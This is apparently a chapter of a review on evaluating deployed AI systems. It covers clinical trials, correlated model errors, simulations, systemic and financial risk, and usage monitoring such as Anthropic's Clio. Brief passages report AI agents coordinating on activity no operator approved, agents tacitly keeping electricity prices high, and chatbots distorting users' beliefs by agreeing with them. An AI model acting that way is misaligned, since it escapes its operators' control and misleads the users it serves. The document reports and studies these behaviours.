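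Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to check that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 18% fell just within that margin. The result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers but only weak evidence for a reduction.

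Even 106,000 women were too few to settle the matter because interval cancers are rare. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, a standard formula gives the number of women needed in each group as

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 590,000

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That is about eleven times the size of this trial.

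The trial needed years of follow-up because interval cancers are diagnosed after one screening and before the next. Sweden invites most women to screening every 1.5 to 2 years, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains, so the researchers had to wait that long to learn whose cancers the screening had missed. They also had to wait to calculate the share of cancers detected at screening, because the total includes the missed ones.

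The trial measured the combined effect of the AI and the radiologists on the women screened, which a benchmark of images could not have done. For a benchmark, researchers could collect old scans from women who later developed cancer and count how many the AI marks as suspicious. But a mark helps only if a radiologist believes it and calls the woman back, and the AI might also make radiologists less attentive to scans it does not mark.

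### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Field studies of language models in routine care are newer. One of the largest took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Penda gave half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes and decisions as they worked. A green light meant no concerns, a yellow light meant advice the clinician could ignore, and a red light meant a warning the clinician had to read before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

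Independent doctors then checked the records of the visits for clinical errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

The evidence that patients got better is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up on their own, so better treatment may make little difference to this figure. The doctors' ratings could exaggerate the benefit, because they were based on written records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Fuller notes could account for part of the largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors.

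Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The model may have been more sensitive than the doctors, or its ratings may have been biased towards records shaped by a related model. A study that relied only on automatic grading would have reported a considerably larger benefit.

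Much of what Penda learned was about when to give advice. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tried checking decisions as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the advice came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. At one point, closing a red warning triggered another check of unfinished notes, which could produce a run of inappropriate warnings. A benchmark of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would not have revealed these sociotechnical problems.

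The tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice, but clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid a warning. Removing the tool for a few weeks would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether any clinicians had come to depend on it.

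Safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. If the tool was in use for about 20,000 visits and staff had noticed every harm, then by the rule of three, the true rate would be below roughly one in 6,700 visits. But a clinician who accepts bad advice may not realise it was bad, so the real limit is probably higher.

### Making results comparable across sites

A school or a bank can learn little from Penda's error rates. Even two schools that study the same chatbot may measure such different things that nobody can combine their results. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a common procedure, which they presented at a conference in 2026. The name comes from its six stages, which they illustrate with an imaginary classroom chatbot:

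- *Contextualize.* Teachers, school leaders and the community describe what concerns them. The evaluators turn this into a named concept, such as over-reliance, meaning that people defer their own judgement to the chatbot.
- *Identify.* The evaluators decide what evidence would show over-reliance and how to collect it.
- *Represent.* They run trials with varied groups of people, including some who do not normally use AI.
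- *Compare.* They count, for example, how often teachers check a quiz written by the chatbot, and set this beside transcripts, pupils' results and automated tests.
- *Learn.* They discuss the findings with the schools and work out what to change.
- *Extend.* They keep watching for changes in use, from single pupils up to the whole school district, and feed what they learn into the next round.

The framework's first stage is called context specification. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates this stage with a railway operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. The operator's staff might worry that the tool creates extra work or shifts blame onto frontline employees. The evaluators label these concerns productivity and accountability, then write down how the tool might affect each one.

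Some questions about an AI system require observation where it is used. A busy recruiter may read only the top of a ranked list of applicants, so the ranking can determine who gets an interview even though the recruiter formally makes the choice. Testing the model shows how it orders the names, but someone has to watch recruiters work to learn how far down the list they read.

CIRCLE makes results comparable by having every site use the same concepts and measures, but the same measure may mean different things at different sites. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that even benchmarks for the same harm could rank models quite differently. In one school, teachers might open every quiz because the head teacher requires it and approve it without reading. In another, they might check only a few but rewrite them thoroughly. Judged by the number of checks, the first school would seem less reliant on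 the chatbot, when it is probably more reliant. Confirming that the measure means the same thing at each site would require some local observation, which adds to the cost. Schwartz and colleagues have so far offered a design, without results from real schools to show how well it works.

### Cost, delay and transfer

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. Even large developers leave much of it for later. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google framework that relies on benchmarks, automatic graders and expert reviewers. The framework recommends pilots or gradual releases as a product nears launch. It treats tracking patients' health afterwards as a long-term ideal, partly because different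 organisations hold the necessary data.

Delay is a more serious problem for some systems than for others. Almost five years passed between the first enrolment in the Swedish trial and the publication of its results on interval cancers. Penda's paper came out about six months after the new version of its tool launched, but stronger models had already appeared. Penda can easily switch to a newer model because its tool works through written instructions to a general-purpose one. But the new model may warn clinicians more or less often, and Penda found that people ignored warnings when there were too many. After a switch, the old results would be a reasonable starting point, but Penda would need to check them again.

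Sites that agree to a study are also unusual. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. An earlier reminder system without AI and other efforts to improve quality had raised its clinicians' adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Penda's staff spent months adjusting AI Consult, and employees of Penda, OpenAI and the county government wrote the paper. The results may still be right, but a clinic that only bought access to the same model should not expect to match them. Sites where an AI system has already caused trouble are presumably less eager to invite researchers.

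A tool that works equally well in another country may still bring less benefit there. Primary care in Kenya relies largely on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits without the tool. If another country's clinics made such errors in 10% of visits and the tool still prevented 16% of them, it would prevent one error in about 63 visits instead of one in 18, while clinicians might have to read just as many warnings. The Swedish results also depend on local practice, because a trial in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan would compare the AI with a different standard.

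Organisations can reduce the cost by building a study into a launch they had already planned. Most can't give a new system to everyone on the same day, so they can choose at random who gets it first and compare the groups until the rest have it. People in the second group may pick up habits from colleagues in the first, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The comparison also ends when everyone has the system, which is when a mistake shared by all the clinics would matter most.

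## Simulations and population data on systemic risk

To learn what happens once a whole society uses AI, researchers have to simulate that society or collect data about it. They could look for many kinds of harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reviews 86 documents on large-scale risks from AI, selected from 1,781 found in academic databases. It lists 13 categories of systemic risk, in the broad sense of EU law, and 50 sources that might contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, warfare, discrimination, pollution, concentrated power, harm to animals and irreversible changes in human relationships.

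The list records the risks that academics have written about. The researchers did not judge whether these risks are plausible or how large they are. They note that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually, so one measurement is unlikely to capture even one category. It is easier to study mechanisms that could operate in many of the categories, such as AI systems all making the same mistake, AI systems triggering reactions in one another, or users together overloading an institution that everyone relies on.

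### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

The example of the 1,000 clinics compared two extremes, in which the clinics' mistakes were either unrelated or identical. Most real cases probably fall in between. Statisticians describe them with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one clinic's mistake gives no information about another's and 1 if the clinics always go wrong together. If N clinics each make a mistake with probability p, the variance of the number of mistaken clinics is

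variance = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each clinic adds p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other clinics. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the number typically is from its average.

With 1,000 clinics and a 1% error rate, an average of ten clinics make a mistake, whatever the correlation (ρ) between their mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so the number of mistaken clinics is nearly always between 0 and 20. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Every chatbot would score 99% on a benchmark in both cases.

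A correlation of 0.1 may sound small. It is roughly what the clinics would have if they divided themselves evenly among ten chatbots whose errors were unrelated:

| Chatbots in use | Correlation | Average number of mistaken clinics | Standard deviation | Chance that 100 or more are mistaken | Chance that all 1,000 are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different ones | 0 | 10 | 3 | almost zero | almost zero |
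| Ten, each in 100 clinics | about 0.1 | 10 | 31 | 9.6% | almost zero |
| One | 1 | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Using ten chatbots instead of one makes it more likely that many clinics will go wrong together, but the number affected will usually be much smaller. A health service that could cope with 100 misled clinics but not with 1,000 should prefer ten chatbots to one.

Adding more clinics does not solve the problem when their mistakes are correlated. When mistakes are unrelated, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the average as the number of clinics grows, which is why insurers like to have many customers. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about three times the average even for a million clinics.

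The formula covers mistakes that the clinics could make at the same time. On an ordinary day, 1,000 patients have different complaints, so even if every clinic used the same chatbot, its errors would be scattered. The correlation becomes dangerous when all the clinics face the same question in the same week, as they would with a new infection.

### How often different models make the same mistake

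A health ministry that buys ten chatbots gets the full benefit of having ten only if their errors are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models' errors are often related. They analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a harder set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, against 13% by chance.

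Models from the same company tended to match more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem to overlap more.

These percentages measure how often two models chose the same answer on questions both got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. How often one model errs when another does also matters for the 1,000 clinics.

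Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, provide some evidence on shared failures in newer systems. They gave 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays, to seven products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each product passed between five and eight cases, and all seven failed the same 11. If each product had failed independently at its own rate, they would be expected to share about six failures. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

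Doctors had picked these cases because each contained something likely to mislead an AI system, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary patients. Pairs of products both passed or both failed on 74.4% of cases, modestly more than the 66.8% that Sharma and colleagues calculated for independent failures. A second chatbot would therefore still catch some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than if their failures were independent.

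A vote among several models may not help much either. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, a majority of the products chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, so a vote would have given the wrong answer in those cases.

Buyers may do better to measure how much models differ than to rely on company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, much as a zip program compresses files. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they have a lot of structure in common.

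Pairs of models with less structure in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. When Tieman and Markou had groups of five models vote, the groups they had selected for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That is a useful gain from a check that needs few resources, but most of the wrong answers remain.

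### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such measurements depend heavily on what researchers assume independent models would do. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, for a total agreement of 68%.

Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model gets 60% of the hard ones right. Each still scores 80%, and their errors on any given hard question are still unrelated. But they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would report eight percentage points of excess agreement, all of it due to the mix of easy and hard questions.

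Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues point out a weakness in their correction. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so researchers have to estimate it from the models' answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions that fall in it just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, but correlations among them appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement.

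They conclude that the larger leaderboard, which has many openly available models, shows some real excess agreement, because its models cluster by developer and family. They cannot tell whether the other leaderboard does too.

When models appear to make the same error, they may be right and the answer key wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On one question every model chose the same answer, and on six more all but one did. The paper traces this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

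If all 1,000 clinics miss an infection in the same week, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the chatbots missed it because their developers trained them on similar data, a human doctor or a model trained on different data could catch the mistake. If the infection is hard to recognise, doctors without AI might have missed it too. In that case AI has added less risk than the correlation between the chatbots' errors suggests, and buying a second chatbot will not remove that risk. To find out which explanation applies, researchers would have to give doctors the same cases and compare their mistakes with the chatbots'.

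### Simulations of interacting systems

Clinics can make the same mistake even if their chatbots never affect each other. When AI systems respond to each other, they can also produce outcomes that none would produce alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how this might happen in an electricity market where AI agents trade power. If many agents react to a falling price by selling, they push the price down further. Agents might also learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In both cases, every agent could be working as its owner intended.

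Darius and colleagues present these as scenarios, which help people decide what to look for but do not show how likely they are. Agents have acted together harmfully in at least one real case. Tieman and Markou mention a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on activity that no operator had approved.

Researchers can go a step further and let AI systems interact in a simulation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* describes markets in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions. The price in such a market combines the judgements of all the participants, so it should be more accurate than a typical participant, provided they make different mistakes. Copies of the same model mostly made the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N agents are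 worth is roughly

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The margin of error was about five percentage points, so the market may not actually have been worse, but adding nine agents brought little or no benefit. Traders in a real market would have different information and instructions, which might make copies of one model disagree more often.

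Kim and colleagues built a more detailed simulation, in which firms in a job market use language models to rank applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions. They then compared several arrangements, including all firms using the same model, each firm picking a model at random, and firms ranking applicants by lottery.

Kim and colleagues first counted the applicants whom no firm interviewed. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms each chose interviewees by a separate lottery, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and leave out 75% of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, but the figure shows how far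 different models agreed about whom to reject.

Kim and colleagues then added competition for staff. Each of the 30 firms could hire one person, and each applicant preferred some firms to others. If an applicant turned down an offer, the firm moved on to the next person on its list. The result changed considerably:

- Applicants who found work got jobs that they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The model's favourites received many offers and could choose among them.
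- Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work under the lottery, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. A shared model therefore did less damage to people who could not apply widely.
- Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they shared one randomly chosen model. The applicants whom human raters considered best were then less likely to be hired by anyone. Firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to make the same mistakes.

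A shared model therefore looks very bad for applicants when measured by the number of interviews, but fairly good when measured by the jobs successful applicants get. Both results are valid, and they differ because firms in the second simulation kept making offers until they had filled their posts.

The second simulation also leaves out some of the most important questions about work. It has 30 posts and 60 applicants, so 30 people find jobs under every arrangement, and it cannot show whether AI reduces employment. The applicants' preferences are random, every firm follows its ranking, and nobody rewrites a CV to get a better score from the model. Kim and colleagues wanted to test predictions from economic theory, and the simulation does that well. Learning which assumptions hold would require data from real employers.

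### Pressure on a shared institution

An institution can come under strain even if no AI system makes a mistake. On arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. Monthly submissions about doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then about doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

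Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that AI tools are helping to drive this growth and that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From October 1, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris calls a "stopgap". Gault (2026), in 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who slice one study into several articles. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

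One thin paper does almost no harm, since it costs a moderator a few minutes. The trouble comes from the total, and it can grow much faster than the number of papers. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and one team working through them,

average delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a team can handle 100 papers a day. If 45 arrive each day, the average delay is 26 minutes. Doubling that to 90 papers raises the delay to 2.4 hours, and adding another nine raises it to 24 hours. Testing an AI writing tool by grading the papers written with it would not reveal this effect, because every paper could be acceptable.

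The chair of the advisory council said, however, that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. So arXiv's problem is partly misuse by a minority, which a limit on submissions per author can address. A limit would do much less if every researcher wrote one more paper a year.

A rise in submissions also does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has capped how much science can enter the record each month based on how much time its volunteers have. A researcher who uses AI to get from a question to a result in days may have more than two good papers a month to share. The monthly totals cannot settle this disagreement, because a breakthrough and a piece of filler each count as one submission. Expert grades for a sample of papers from before and after the surge would be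 more informative.

The limit's effect is not yet clear. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. The limit may have prevented a larger increase, or growth might have slowed anyway, and there is no version of arXiv without the limit for comparison.

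### The problem of attribution

The same difficulty affects most claims about what AI has done to a society. The effect of AI on employment, for example, is

effect = employment today − employment today if there had been no AI

and nobody can observe the second quantity. In an experiment, a control group takes its place. But chatbots spread to most of the world within a few years, so hardly any country could serve as an untouched control. Interest rates, trade and habits left over from the pandemic also changed during those years. And the effects may be slow, because a company may stop replacing people who leave long before it dismisses anyone.

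Call centres are a good example because chatbots answer routine questions well. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. But employment seems to be growing in the Philippines, a centre of the industry. The national industry association estimates that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

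Both figures can be right. Companies in rich countries may have moved work to the Philippines to save money, with or without AI. AI may also have made Filipino workers more productive and so more attractive to hire. The Philippine figure includes other business services, which may have grown while call centres did not. These explanations imply different effects of AI, but the two totals are consistent with all of them.

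Even the estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated globally depends on what would have happened without it. If employment in the industry would have stayed at its peak, AI has reduced it by 5.3%. If employment would have kept growing by 3% a year, a hypothetical but ordinary rate, it is now about 13% lower than it would have been. If it would have shrunk by 5% anyway, AI has had almost no effect.

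The number of jobs is also only a proxy for how workers are doing. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Because they were still employed, a count of all employed people would not show the drop in pay.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Researchers can sometimes recover a control group if places adopt AI at different times. Suppose a company introduces a chatbot in its northern call centres in 2025 and in its southern ones in 2027. During 2025 and 2026, the number of staff falls by 8% in the north and by 3% in the south. (These figures are invented.) Economists would estimate the effect by subtracting one change from the other:

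estimated effect = change in the north − change in the south = −8% − (−3%) = −5 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both regions equally, such as a recession. It works only if the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. That is doubtful if the company chose to start in the north because business there was already declining. Researchers can check whether the regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years, or persuade the company to choose at random which region gets the chatbot first.

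The regions must also not affect each other. If the chatbot makes the northern centres so cheap that they take over calls from the south, southern workers also lose their jobs because of AI. Subtracting those losses as if they would have happened anyway makes the effect look too small. This is a particular problem for systemic risks, which often spread from one place to another. Comparing larger units helps, because two countries usually share less work than two offices of one company, but there are fewer countries to compare.

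When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly everyone got access at once. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for ChatGPT's influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three language models made similar errors on 568 of the site's questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. If forecasters had begun to copy chatbots, their forecasts might have lost some of the variety that makes a crowd accurate.

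Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but the models were often right, and the crowd would have moved towards the truth anyway as news came in. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd had moved only about 0.2 percentage points closer for every ten points between it and the models, a result consistent with no influence.

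This is weak evidence that chatbots had no influence. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. The models were also newer than the ChatGPT that people could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy a chatbot's forecasts. A similar study of students or small investors might get a different result.

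### What financial authorities monitor

Financial authorities have to look for vulnerabilities before a crisis happens. These are conditions that would make a shock spread further or do more damage, whatever caused the shock. This approach largely avoids the problem of attribution, because an authority can worry about a bank's debts without proving that they have harmed anyone.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, applied this approach in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Its concerns include dependence on a few suppliers and the possibility that firms with similar models will trade in similar ways. Authorities can ask banks which AI systems they use, what they use them for and who supplies them. From the answers, they can calculate a standard measure of concentration:

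concentration = sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares

This is the chance that two banks picked at random have the same supplier. It is 1 with one supplier, 0.25 with four that have equal shares and 0.1 with ten. If banks with the same supplier always made the same mistakes, and other banks' mistakes were unrelated, this chance would also be the average correlation in the formula for the 1,000 clinics. In practice the correlation could be higher, because models from different companies share some errors, or lower, because two banks may use the same model for different tasks. A survey of suppliers still gives an early indication of how exposed the banks are to a shared failure, which a benchmark score does not.

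Other vulnerabilities come from how AI is financed rather than how models behave. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing to pay for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also thought share prices still looked high on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

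Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the same maker's chips. If demand for AI disappoints, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. Lenders who lose money on AI bonds might then lend less to companies with no connection to AI. This would be contagion, which is systemic risk in the older, financial sense.

Testing a model could not reveal this risk, because a developer could earn too little to repay its debts even if its model answered every question correctly and refused every dangerous request. Better models could reduce the risk by bringing in more revenue, or increase it by encouraging companies to borrow more.

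Heavy borrowing can continue for years or end without a crisis, so the Bank's warning is not a forecast. Authorities estimate the possible damage with stress tests. They assume a shock, such as a steep fall in share prices, and calculate what banks would lose. Like the simulated job market, a stress test depends on assumptions about how people would react, including whether frightened investors would all sell at once. It also requires knowing who has lent to whom, which is hard to find out when financing is opaque.

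## Monitoring deployed systems through usage records

Usage monitoring is the ongoing analysis of records of how people use a deployed system and how it behaves. A company that runs a popular chatbot can observe far more people this way than any experiment could recruit. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. Monitoring can detect problems that affect one user in several thousand, which most trials would miss, and researchers don't have to invent tasks for the users.

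### Three classes of information after release

Conversations are only one source of information about a system after its release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three classes:

| Class | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration | How many requests a model receives from hospitals | Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers |
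| Application use | What patients ask a health chatbot | The developer of the application |
| Impacts and incidents | Missed diagnoses, or changes in employment | Mostly people outside the AI industry, who gather it through surveys, statistics and incident reports |

One company may hold more than one class of usage records. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application, so it has the first two classes. When someone practises a language with Duolingo Max, an application built on an OpenAI model, Duolingo receives the usage data. The host processes the same messages, but its customers often expect it to keep them private. Anyone can run an openly available model on their own computers, and records of that use are hard to collect because they are scattered among many small operators.

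Stein and colleagues argue that the three classes are most useful when linked. In the example of the 1,000 clinics, the host might know that all the clinics depend on one model, the chatbot's developer would know what patients asked, and the health ministry would know how many infections went undiagnosed. It would take all three to trace the missed outbreak to the shared model. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect such information, and point out that the UK's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies.

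### Studying conversations without reading them

Staff could never read millions of conversations a day, and users confide things that they would not want a stranger to see. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to get around both problems. It has language models do the reading, in four main steps:

1. *Summarise.* A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
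2. *Cluster.* Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that lie close together.
3. *Remove identifying detail.* Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
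4. *Count.* Analysts see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group, but not the conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic's safety team uses Clio, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. A test that scored one conversation at a time would have passed them all. However, Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse, because one case does not form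 a group.

*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) describes an index of how people use Claude at work, based on about a million conversations from one week. Anthropic published the data and planned to update the index every six months. It has since used similar methods to study about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes comparable systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into categories that staff define beforehand, which makes counts easier to compare over time but unexpected uses harder to notice.

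### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Clio can also help to study sociotechnical harms. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might "disempower" users, by which they mean making people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

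- *Distorted beliefs.* The chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.
- *Distorted value judgements.* The user might let the chatbot decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Distorted actions.* The user might hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending romantic messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. For conversations rated moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. The researchers then clustered descriptions of these conversations to see what typically went wrong.

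Serious cases were rare. Sharma and colleagues convert some of the rates into numbers of conversations by imagining a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, and the same multiplication gives the other figures below:

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
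| Signs that a user had taken a distorted action | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

When the chatbot distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who judged the chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore make the problem worse.

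All these rates depend on the automated ratings. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts it as agreement when a human rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe. The rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 severe conversations out of 1.5 million. The analysis of distorted beliefs drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, so roughly 6,000 were rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated 600 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe group would be misclassified, and the test might hardly show it. The model could just as well have rated severe conversations as moderate.

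The published margins of error do not cover classifier mistakes. For adopted distorted beliefs, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, because the sample is so large. But the interval reflects only random variation in which conversations the researchers drew, and a larger sample would not correct a classifier that misjudges certain conversations.

Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound, since users may never notice that a chatbot has misled them, or may regret following its advice without returning to say so. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. The argument is convincing about missed cases, but false alarms raise the estimate, so it is a lower bound only if false alarms are less common than missed cases.

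### ChatGPT users with signs of a mental health crisis

OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025, gives these initial estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
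| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI did not give the numbers of people. The Decoder calculated them in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, using the figure of 800 million weekly users. That figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

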